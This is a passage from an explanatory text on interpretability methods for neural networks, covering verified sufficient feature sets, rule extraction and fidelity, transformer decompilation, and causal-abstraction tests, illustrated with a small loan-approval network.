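Bassan and colleagues also checked two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets by sampling inputs and don't prove that the sets are sufficient. On each of the three datasets, at most 25 percent of the sets either method found were sufficient. On CIFAR-10, only 3 percent were for Anchors and none were for SIS. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but the sets it found usually didn't guarantee the decision, at least by this strict standard.

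*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at a time. It has to check them jointly, because two pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together, as with income and savings. It therefore calculates how far each pixel could push the result towards each rival class, adds up these worst cases, and frees a batch only if the total can't overturn the decision. Then it calculates tighter bounds, assuming that only a limited number of further pixels will vary, and looks for another batch.

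The comparison was with VeriX+, an earlier program that uses an exact verifier. Each cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
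| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

These networks are small, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 units each. FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller sets on all except the fully connected traffic-sign network, where its set was larger. FAME's bounds are approximate, so on its own it may keep pixels that an exact verifier would free. The last column therefore adds VeriX+.

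Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated batches freed 476 pixels on average and took about 32 minutes per image. The paper also reports 241 freed pixels for the full pipeline and doesn't explain the difference. Going by these figures, the explanations kept between about 550 and 780 pixels, more than half of the image.

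### When the verifier runs out of time

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that exact minimal sets are feasible for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. On larger networks, verifiers need a time limit, and the usual procedure keeps a pixel in the explanation if time runs out. The set is still sufficient, but nobody has shown that the pixel needs to be in it.

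This can affect the whole explanation. De Palma and colleagues ran the procedure on a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, with a 60-second limit per query. The procedure took about four hours per MNIST image and kept an average of 452 pixels over three images. The verifier hadn't found a decision-changing input for any of those pixels.

Their alternative puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries, which makes decision-changing inputs easier to find. It took 74 minutes per image and kept 457 pixels. It found a change of decision for 207 of these, and 249 remained undecided. In one digit image, the pixels with a known change of decision outlined a recognisable change of shape, while the undivided set covered too much of the image to be interpretable.

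Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still too limited for state-of-the-art models. None of these systems has explained the output of a large language model in this way.

### What a minimal set leaves out

An exact minimal set contains only features needed to guarantee the decision. For example, it may be true that everyone with a job, a high income and a particular postcode gets the same decision. If the job and income alone guarantee that decision, the explanation leaves out the postcode, because the verifier uses the network's weights to check whether each feature is needed.

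The method doesn't remove idle weights, however. The proof that {*b*, *c*} guarantees approval may use every weight in the network, although it needs only one of the two units. The explanation also doesn't contain a general rule. It covers only the applicants who share these two entries, and doesn't describe how the network treats anyone else or how it combines the features. Strevens's procedure can remove laws as well as particular facts, whereas this one always keeps the whole network as a single premise.

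### Dependence on the permitted inputs

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on which inputs are permitted. Suppose the lender's records show that everyone with savings also has a steady job, and the lender sets the verifier to ignore applicants with savings but no steady job. Savings alone now guarantee approval, since an applicant with savings must have a job. Although the network's weights are the same, the minimal sufficient sets for applicant (1,1,1,1) become {*c*} and {*a*, *b*}, and the contrastive ones become {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}.

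Gomes and colleagues cite work by Gorji and Rubin on adding background constraints of this kind. The constraints can make explanations shorter and keep the verifier from checking applicants who don't exist. But they also hide part of the reason for the decision. The network refuses anyone who has savings and no job, and an applicant couldn't tell this from reading "approved because of savings". If someone with savings and no job does apply, the guarantee fails. A constraint that comes from the meaning of the form, such as "a person can't be both under 18 and over 65", is much safer than one based on a pattern in past applications.

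Cuartas Granada and colleagues found a similar effect with words. For one rejected word, "ceccd", the second letter alone guarantees rejection if the other letters can change only into other single letters. If they can each become a string of any length, the explanation must also include the third letter.

For images, researchers usually let each pixel outside the set change by at most a fixed radius, often 0.01 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes verification easier but greatly weakens the guarantee. For example, a set of 204 pixels at radius 0.01 guarantees the label only if every other pixel stays within 0.01 of its original value.

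The loan network shows what can go wrong. Suppose that its entries can be any numbers and that each may differ from the entry of applicant (1,1,1,1) by at most the radius:

| Radius | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | the empty set |
| 0.5 | {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*} |
| 1 | {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} |

At radius 0.4 the lowest possible score is 0.02, so the network approves even when no feature is fixed. The empty set therefore meets the definition of an abductive explanation, but it gives the applicant no reason for the decision. It shows only that all inputs within this radius get the same decision, and no other real applicants fall within it. Boumazouza and colleagues treat the empty set as a case where no valid explanation exists, and they leave such images out of their averages.

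The radius has a large effect in practice too. When Bassan and colleagues raised it from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. Someone who wants a short explanation can get one by choosing a small radius, so a reviewer can learn very little from an explanation's size without knowing the radius.

### Large sets and probabilistic guarantees

Even a minimal set can be too big to use. A list of 200 pixels shows where the evidence lies, but not which pattern in those pixels matters. Location can still be informative. In the traffic-sign tests, 93 percent of the pixels chosen by Bassan and colleagues' method lay on the sign, compared with 60 percent for Anchors.

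One response is to ask for a high probability instead of a guarantee. A set then counts as sufficient if fixing its features keeps the decision the same for at least, say, 95 percent of the permitted inputs. Gomes and colleagues cite Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck for explanations of this kind. If all 16 applicants are equally common, those with a steady job are approved 75 percent of the time. A lender who accepts a 70 percent threshold can therefore explain the approval by the job, without mentioning income or savings.

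The result now depends on how common each type of applicant is, which the lender has to estimate. Adding a feature to the set can also lower the probability of the decision, whereas it could never break a guarantee. For an approved applicant with a job, a high income and no savings, fixing the job gives a probability of 75 percent, and fixing the lack of savings as well reduces it to 50 percent. The deletion algorithm relies on added features never turning a sufficient set into an insufficient one, so a single pass no longer ensures that the result is minimal.

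### Many sets, smallest sets and feature attribution

Applicant (1,1,1,1) has only two abductive explanations because only one pair of features can substitute for each other. A network could instead approve applicants who meet at least one requirement in each of 30 pairs. An applicant who meets all 60 requirements would then have more than a billion abductive explanations, one for every way of choosing one requirement from each pair. There would be only 30 contrastive explanations, one for each pair, so the contrastive list would be far easier to read.

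If there are many minimal sets, the smallest seems a natural choice, but the deletion algorithm doesn't necessarily find it. When savings always come with a job, {*a*, *b*} and {*c*} are both minimal, and the order of testing determines which one the algorithm returns. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues got sets averaging 153 pixels when they tested the least influential pixels first, and 231 when they tested pixels in their order in the image. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME's sets averaged 322 features, fewer than the 338 of VeriX+'s minimal sets, although FAME's sets might not be minimal.

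Finding a smallest set is harder than answering a single query. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find one for every network using only polynomially many verifier calls. They prove that this holds even for networks whose score is a sum of parts that each depend on a few features. If each part depends on only one feature, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of features.

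Their remedy is a stricter test that treats the parts separately. The loan network's score is already such a sum, with one part for each unit. Applicant (1,1,1,1) can lose 1.7 points before the decision changes. Freeing income and the postcode can lower the first unit's part by 1.2 points but cannot lower the second's, so the decision cannot change. Freeing the job as well can lower the parts by 1.2 and 1, a total of 2.2, which is more than the 1.7 allowed. With bounds on these losses, a solver can look for the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total loss within that limit. The test rejects some sufficient sets because it lets a free feature take different values in different parts at the same time.

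A smallest set is no fairer a choice than the others, since there may be several of the same size, and it may include savings when the applicant thinks of their income as the reason. Cuartas Granada and colleagues instead calculate the share of all abductive explanations that contain each feature, which they call formal feature attribution. For applicant (1,1,1,1), the job scores 1, income and savings score 0.5 each, and the postcode scores 0.

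They describe the measure as unbiased, and it does remove the effect of testing order, but it still depends on how the form divides up the information. If the lender recorded savings in two fields, either of which was sufficient together with the job, the minimal sets would be the job with income, the job with the first savings field, and the job with the second. Income's score would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although its role in the decision would be the same. The calculation also needs every abductive explanation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues found them all for many automata, with an average of 50 each, but about 1,000 of their test cases exceeded a ten-minute limit. For an image classifier where computing one set takes hours, computing all of them is impractical.

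### What to report with the set

Someone who gives "a steady job and savings" as an abductive explanation has made several choices that the words don't reveal. A reviewer needs to know:

- which statement the set guarantees, such as the same decision or a score within certain limits
- which values the free features could take, including any radius and any background constraints, and where the constraints came from
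- what counts as one feature, for example a pixel or a single colour channel of a pixel
- whether the set is sufficient only, minimal or smallest, and in what order the program tested the features
- which verifier it used, with what time limit, and which features are in the set only because time ran out
- whether other minimal sets exist, and how the lender chose this one
- for a probabilistic guarantee, the threshold and the assumed distribution of inputs

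## Extracting rules and measuring how well they match the network

An abductive explanation covers only some applicants, so a lender who wants to know how the network treats everyone needs a general rule. Computer scientists call the search for such rules rule extraction, and they worked on it long before explainable AI became a field. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on rule extraction. The earliest method dates from 1988, and most methods suit only shallow networks, which have few layers.

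An extracted rule is a kind of surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. The usual test of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network.

### Building rules from the layers

Decompositional extraction finds rules for parts of the network and joins them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a method of this kind called ECLAIRE:

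1. Run the network on a set of sample inputs and record its decisions.
2. Take one hidden layer and fit "if–then" rules that predict the decision from that layer's values.
3. Take one of these rules and note which sample inputs meet its condition.
4. Fit new rules that predict, from the input features alone, whether an input meets the condition.
5. Put the new conditions in place of the old one and keep the decision.
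6. Do this for every rule and every hidden layer, and pool the results. If the pooled rules disagree about an input, the majority decides.

The loan network has one hidden layer. Over the 16 possible applicants, h1 takes the values 0, 0.2, 1 and 1.2, and h2 is either 0 or 1. The network approves whenever h1 is at least 1 or h2 is 1, so the second step can produce these rules:

- If h1 is above 0.6, approve.
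- If h2 is above 0.5, approve.
- If neither holds, refuse.

h1 is above 0.6 for exactly those applicants who have a high income and a steady job, and h2 is above 0.5 for exactly those who have a steady job and savings. Substituting these conditions gives "approve if the applicant has a steady job and either a high income or savings", which matches the network on all 16 applicants. The postcode drops out because its 0.2 never takes h1 past 0.6.

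Two earlier methods, DeepRED and REM-D, replace each part of a condition separately. If a condition has four parts and each part needs five alternative rules, this produces 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer. ECLAIRE replaces the condition as a whole, so its running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the amount of data and the number of layers.

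### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

Pedagogical extraction learns rules from the network's outputs, without using its internal values. The classic example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the mid-1990s. It builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a decision, using the network's outputs as training labels instead of the correct answers. Each question divides the examples, so soon few are left on any branch. TREPAN therefore generates new inputs that belong on the branch and runs the network on them to get their labels.

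For the loan network, the best first question is whether the applicant has a steady job. The network refuses all eight applicants without one and approves six of the eight with one. Asking about income and then savings completes the tree, which matches all 16 decisions. Stopping after the first question gives the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady job", which matches 14.

Growing a tree one question at a time fails when no single feature is informative. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points, each with ten random features between 0 and 1. The correct answer was 1 if exactly one of the first two features rounded to 1, a pattern called XOR. Asking about only one of these features doesn't help predict the answer. A network learned the task with 96.6 percent accuracy, but a tree learner trained on the network's answers found no usable rule, and its fidelity was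 53 percent. ECLAIRE's fidelity was 91.4 percent, because the network's hidden layers had already combined the two features.

### Four measures from the 1990s

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a scheme for classifying extraction methods in 1995. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues present it, the scheme judges the quality of extracted rules by four measures:

- fidelity, or how often the rules agree with the network
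- accuracy, or how often the rules give the correct answer
- consistency, or whether the rules still make the same predictions after the network has gone through a different training session
- comprehensibility, which researchers usually measure by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each

A rule with perfect fidelity repeats the network's mistakes, such as refusing people who would have repaid.

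Poor consistency can come from the network or from the extraction method. On the XOR task, REM-D produced an average of 3,337 rules over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE produced an average of 87, with a standard deviation of 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute REM-D's variation to its part-by-part substitution, which multiplies small differences between trees.

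The table gives the fidelity of three methods on six tasks, with the average number of rules in brackets. "Fitted tree" is a pedagogical method that trains a standard tree learner on the network's answers.

| Task | REM-D | Fitted tree | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.2% (3,337) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast tumours, by immune staining | 92.3% (1,573) | 93.0% (22) | 94.7% (48) |
| Breast tumours, by tissue type | 89.4% (71) | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) |
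| Particle physics, MAGIC | 81.1% (3,617) | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.1% (151) | 94.6% (1,485) |
| 26 letters | 4.0% (13,144) | 60.3% (468) | 55.7% (1,219) |

Using the hidden layers helped greatly on XOR. On the tumour and physics tasks, it gained at most 2 percentage points over the fitted tree and needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters it did worse, until Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let ECLAIRE treat the raw input as an extra layer, which raised fidelity to 64.7 percent with 1,842 rules. That is too many rules for a person to read, as are the 1,485 for MiniBooNE.

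For tissue type, the fidelity of 89.4 percent is weak evidence that ECLAIRE's rules capture what the network learned. In that dataset, 91.3 percent of the tumours belong to one type, so always naming that type would be right 91.3 percent of the time. ECLAIRE's rules were right 88.9 percent of the time and the network 91.2 percent. The fidelity could therefore mean little more than that the rules and the network both usually name the common type. A better measure here is how often a model ranks a random tumour of one type above a random tumour of the other, where guessing scores 50 percent. ECLAIRE's rules scored 77.4 percent, the fitted tree 72.5 percent and the network 88.4 percent, so the rules did pick up part of what the network had learned.

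### Rules with the same fidelity

Several rules for the loan network have equal fidelity and different errors:

| Approve if the applicant has | Matches, of 16 | Of the 6 approvals | Of the 10 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a job, and income or savings | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| a job | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| a job and income | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| a job, and income or the postcode | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| (refuse everyone) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

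"Approve if the applicant has a job" wrongly predicts approval for the two applicants who have a job but neither a high income nor savings. "Approve if the applicant has a job and a high income" wrongly predicts refusal for the two who have a job and savings but no high income. The second rule is more useful to an applicant who wants to be sure of approval, since the network approves everyone who satisfies it. The first is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what the network requires, since it approves no one without a job. Both rules have a fidelity of 87.5 percent, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them.

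Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. The rule that uses the postcode has a fidelity of 100 percent on records in which everyone from the postcode has savings and nobody else does. It would fail for any applicant from a different postcode who had a job and savings but not a high income.

Even a match on all 16 applicants doesn't show that the network uses the rule. A points system that gives 2 points for a job, 1 for income and 1 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 3, also matches all 16. The network doesn't add up points this way, and it doesn't evaluate "and" and "or" in the order the rule suggests. One of its units combines income, job and postcode, and the other combines job and savings. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the steps the network actually takes, and checking this requires examining the network's internal values.

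With more features, nobody can test every input. A rule that disagrees with the network on one input in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 random tests. For a small network, a verifier can search for an input on which the rule and the network disagree. If it proves that there is none, the rule is a theorem about the network.

### Programs from transformers

Most extraction methods predate the transformer, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. A rule for a transformer has to work for sequences of any length, which a list of conditions on fixed features can't do.

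Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract short programs instead. They translate a small transformer into a programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging the values there. The translation is exact if a linear step can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the network's values, but it needs a separate variable for every path through the network. A one-layer model for finding the most frequent character in a string became 56 lines of code, and a four-layer model for the same task became 16,201,616 lines.

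The next stage removes lines that have little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables of numbers with simple ready-made operations. Both programs shrank to three lines, which work out how often each character has occurred and give the highest score to the most frequent one.

Another program came from a model trained on brackets nested up to four deep. It compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are open.

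Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90 percent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model make the same predictions at every position on which the model was trained. They trained models on strings shorter than 50 tokens and also tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they found models that handled the longer strings. Extraction succeeded for these models and failed for those that did not handle the longer strings. Models also handled longer strings for 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). Extraction succeeded for nine of those 14 languages and for none of the other three.

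When Huang and colleagues measured the match between program and model only on the string lengths used in training, they extracted programs from some of the models that failed on long strings. Those programs might not describe what the models do with longer strings, which is the behaviour an explanation of the failure would need to cover.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, but suggest that parts of one might be. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Their rules describe features, which are patterns that a separate program finds in the output of an attention head. One feature is active when "If" occurs earlier in the text and the current word is "then". About 100 rules of this type were enough to describe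 most features well, though the rules fitted later layers less closely.

The test compared the 100 texts on which a feature was most active with 100 on which it was inactive. It left out texts on which the feature was weakly active, where a simple rule probably does worse.

They also found rules that depend on something being absent. For example, a feature that responds to the ends of web addresses becomes less active if the word "twitter" appears earlier. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. Those texts are unlikely to show what suppresses the feature, so a rule derived from them may leave out exceptions.

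### Must an explanation be wrong?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation that agreed completely with what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would have needed the model in the first place. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Páez quotes this reasoning against Erasmus and colleagues, who require the premises of an explanation to be true. He argues that they therefore can't accept surrogate models as explanations.

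The loan network shows that an explanation can be simpler than the network and still be correct. The rule "approve if the applicant has a steady job and either a high income or savings" is much shorter than the list of weights and agrees with every decision the network makes. But it doesn't reproduce the network's calculations or scores, so it can't explain why a score is 1.7.

Rudin's other point partly holds, because a lender who has this rule could stop using the network. But the lender may have needed the network to find the rule. In the XOR experiment, rules learned directly from the data were 52.6 percent accurate, while rules that ECLAIRE extracted from a network trained on the same data were 91.8 percent accurate.

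How often a short exact rule exists is another matter, and two lines of research bear on it.

### Exact decision trees

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to turn a ReLU network into a tree with exactly the same outputs. Once we know which units pass on their sums and which give 0, only multiplication and addition remain, and the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The tree asks about each unit in turn, and each branch ends in a formula. For the loan network, the result is:

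| Is a + b + 0.2d above 1? | Is b + c above 1? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | a + 2b + c + 0.2d − 2.5 |
| yes | no | a + b + 0.2d − 1.5 |
| no | yes | b + c − 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

This tree gives the exact score for any numbers in the four fields, not just 0 and 1, but it is harder to read than the rule about jobs, income and savings. Its questions mix several features and include the postcode, which that rule leaves out.

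*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one whose connections never loop back) has an exactly equivalent decision tree. Aytekin's claim also covers networks with other activation functions, but the tree has infinitely many branches if the function is smooth.

The number of branches can double with every unit. A first layer of 64 units already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. Some branches may be impossible to reach because their conditions contradict each other. Aytekin trained a small network to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5, and removing the impossible branches reduced its tree from 16 formulas to five. The shorter tree makes it easy to see that the network has not learned to square numbers outside its training range. For inputs below −1.16, the network computes −3.67x − 3.22, so for −5 it returns about 15.1 instead of 25.

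Removing impossible branches doesn't always make the tree smaller. If each of 64 units depends on a different input, every combination of active and inactive units is possible, so no branch can be removed. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) makes use of the fact that a network can be much smaller than its equivalent tree. In its design, M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ endpoints.

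A more recent program by Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), described in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, converts networks into trees using less time and memory. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to calculate how important each feature is. The conversion may still be infeasible for larger networks and image tasks. An explanation with perfect fidelity is thus always possible for a ReLU network, just as a computation trace is, but it can be far larger than the network.

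### How short can an exact rule be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, approaches the dilemma through Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a function by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if an explanation *g* is simpler than the function *f* it explains by more than a fixed number of bits, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input.

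If *f* and *g* agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so K(f) would be at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption.

This result confirms Rudin's claim in a limited form, because it compares the explanation with the shortest program that does what the network does, not with the network itself. A network with a billion weights may have a very short equivalent program, and by another of Rao's theorems, a function with a short program has an equally short exact explanation. The loan rule is an example. The three-line program for the most frequent character suggests that trained networks can be highly compressible too, although the 90 percent standard allows the program some errors.

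Most possible functions are not compressible. Rao notes that programs of at most *k* bits can compute at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 different functions. There are 65,536 ways to approve or refuse 16 applicants, so descriptions of ten bits or fewer cover at most 2,047 of them, about 3 percent. But training doesn't pick a function at random, and a network that has learned a simple pattern may well be compressible. No general method can calculate K(f), so an auditor can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular network is compressible.

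The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an image of random static that no user will ever submit. To show how size depends on accuracy, Rao considers smooth functions, whose output changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. One way to describe such a function is to divide the inputs into a grid and record one value per cell. With *L* = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, two features between 0 and 1 need 64 cells, and ten features need about a trillion. This is an upper limit, since a function may have a much shorter description, such as the formula a + 2b + c.

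Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Because this conclusion is about all possible models together, it doesn't excuse a company from looking for a short, accurate rule for the model it uses.

### Rules that are true enough

Páez defends surrogate models, though he accepts that they are false. Scientists often use idealisations, simplifications they know to be untrue, such as a frictionless slope. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, he suggests that a surrogate can be "true enough" of its model. The two must behave similarly in the respects that matter to the user, and a scientist may need more detail than a customer.

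By the 1948 standard, the premises of an explanation must be true and must entail what they explain, so an idealised rule can't be a premise unless its exceptions are stated. "The network approves everyone with a steady job" entails that it approves applicant (1,1,1,1), but the rule is false. It is true that the network approves six of the eight possible applicants with a steady job, but this doesn't entail that it approves (1,1,1,1).

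People can still learn from a surrogate rule that gets some inputs wrong. From "Approve if the applicant has a steady job", a manager can correctly learn that nobody without a job gets a loan, and may need nothing more to see how a rise in unemployment would affect lending. But the rule would mislead an applicant who has a job, a low income and no savings. Idealisations in physics work well partly because physicists know when they fail. For example, an engineer ignores friction on ice but not on gravel. People should trust a surrogate rule in the same way only if they know which inputs it gets wrong.

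A surrogate is sometimes unnecessary. One of Páez's examples is a short list of "if–then" rules for estimating stroke risk, which was about as accurate as one standard type of complex model and not much less accurate than others. But Rudin and her co-authors learned that list from patient data, not from another model. The list is itself the model, so it can't misrepresent another one. Rudin recommends using models like this for important decisions.

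### Reporting an extracted rule

A fidelity figure is informative only alongside the inputs behind it, the errors and the size of the rule. A lender could report the simplest useful rule for the loan network like this:

The rule "approve if the applicant has a steady job" uses one feature and matches the network's decision for 14 of the 16 possible applicants, each counted once. It matches all six approvals and eight of the ten refusals. The two errors are applicants with a steady job but neither a high income nor savings, whom the rule approves and the network refuses. Refusing everyone would match 10 of 16.

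For a larger network, the lender should also say where the test inputs came from, whether the extraction method had already used them, and how common each decision is among them. If the inputs come from past records, a second test on inputs that don't follow the patterns in those records can expose a rule that relies on a stand-in, such as postcode in place of savings.

It helps to report how fidelity changes with the size of the rule, as Huang and colleagues do for programs of different lengths. The best rule that uses no features matches the loan network on 10 applicants, and the best rules with one, two and three features match it on 14, 14 and 16. A lender who stopped at two features because the second brought no improvement would miss the three-feature rule, which matches the network exactly.

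## Testing a claim that the network runs a particular algorithm

The exact rule for the loan network and the points system both match all 16 decisions, so comparing outputs can't show which of them is faithful to the network, if either is. There are also two ways to apply the rule:

- Check for a high income and a job, check for a job and savings, and approve if either check succeeds.
- Check for a high income or savings, and approve if the applicant passes this check and also has a job.

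Someone who only wants to predict the network's decisions can use whichever procedure is easiest, but an engineer who wants to change one step of the calculation needs one whose intermediate steps correspond to those inside the network.

The main test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The algorithm and the network must respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. The test applies Woodward's idea of an intervention to the network's internal values.

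### One interchange by hand

The procedure with two checks has two intermediate variables:

P = *a* and *b* (income and job)

Q = *b* and *c* (job and savings)

It approves if P or Q is true. Suppose an engineer claims that unit h1 holds P. To test the claim, take a base applicant (0,1,0,0), who has only a job, and a source applicant (1,1,0,1), who has an income, a job and the postcode.

1. Run the network on the source and save h1, which is 1 + 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.2.
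2. Run it on the base. Both units give 0, the score is −0.5, and the network refuses.
3. Run the base again with 1.2 in place of h1. The score is 1.2 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the network approves.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P is true for the source and Q is false for the base, so the algorithm approves too.

This is an interchange intervention. Interchange accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. The loan network has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and it agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

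A high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because only 64 of the 256 swaps should change the base applicant's decision. If the engineer swapped a unit with no connection to the score, no decision would change, and the accuracy would still be 192 out of 256, or 75 percent.

The procedure that checks for "income or savings" (variable R) fails the test. When the base applicant has only a job, the algorithm approves after the swap if the source has only savings, which makes R true, and refuses if the source has nothing, which makes R false. But both sources give h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, so the network's output after a swap must be the same for both, which means the hidden layer doesn't contain R.

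The points system passes the intervention test too easily. Suppose someone claims that the two hidden units together hold the total. Swapping the total then replaces the whole hidden layer, so the network completes the calculation for the source input, and the accuracy is 100 percent. Yet the hidden layer is identical for an applicant with no points and one with a single point for savings, so it can't contain the total. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents a variable. A reviewer should also check that the variable's value can be recovered from the units said to hold it.

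### Alignment maps

Trained networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers translate a layer's activations with an alignment map before swapping anything. This map is a reversible function that turns the activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Researchers assign some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To perform an interchange on a variable, they translate the base and source activations, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, translate the result back, and run the remaining layers.

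The simplest map leaves the activations as they are. A linear map makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of activations, and most researchers use a rotation. A non-linear map can itself be a neural network, as long as it is reversible.

A method called distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a success with a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must classify whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in any groups of units, but they found them after a rotation.

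Training the map to make the claim hold also creates a risk that the result depends too little on the network, and this risk grows as the map becomes more flexible.

### Any algorithm fits if every map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and for digital images.
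2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give every variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

It follows that every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The proof constructs the map:

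1. Choose coordinates so that each one, by itself, identifies the original activations. A single real number has room for this, because the activations that can arise are countable and the real numbers are not. If nobody swaps anything, translating back restores the original activations and the network answers correctly.
2. Now swap a coordinate. The result combines a label from the source with labels from the base. These labels are enough to work out every variable in the algorithm, and so its output after the swap.
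3. Set the translation back so that this combination goes to an unused setting of the activations that leads to the same output. There are uncountably many such settings, so one is always free.

The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so the remaining layers only have to turn the chosen setting into the output the table lists for it.

The loan network breaks the second assumption, which is why "income or savings" failed. Suppose an engineer adds four hidden units that copy the four inputs and have no connection to the score. Every decision stays the same, but the hidden layer now distinguishes all 16 applicants. A lookup map can then make the network count as running "income or savings". For example, if the source has only savings and the base has only a job, then R is true and the base has a job, so the map returns a setting with h1 = 5. The network approves, as the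 algorithm predicts, although no part of it computes "income or savings".

This is a triviality result, like the 1961 theorems about explanation. It applies only to algorithms that give the right answers, so it implies that an interchange test with unrestricted maps adds nothing to a comparison of outputs.

The assumptions are plausible. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

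### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on networks that had learned a task and on networks with random weights.

The network tested on hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99 percent of the time. For an algorithm that makes both comparisons separately, accuracy with linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, while accuracy with non-linear maps was almost perfect in every layer. A researcher might conclude from the linear maps that the comparisons take place early in the network, so that conclusion depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached more than 80 percent accuracy even in networks with random weights.

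The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99 percent accuracy on those examples. They concluded that the map was probably too small to fit the complicated function in the proof.

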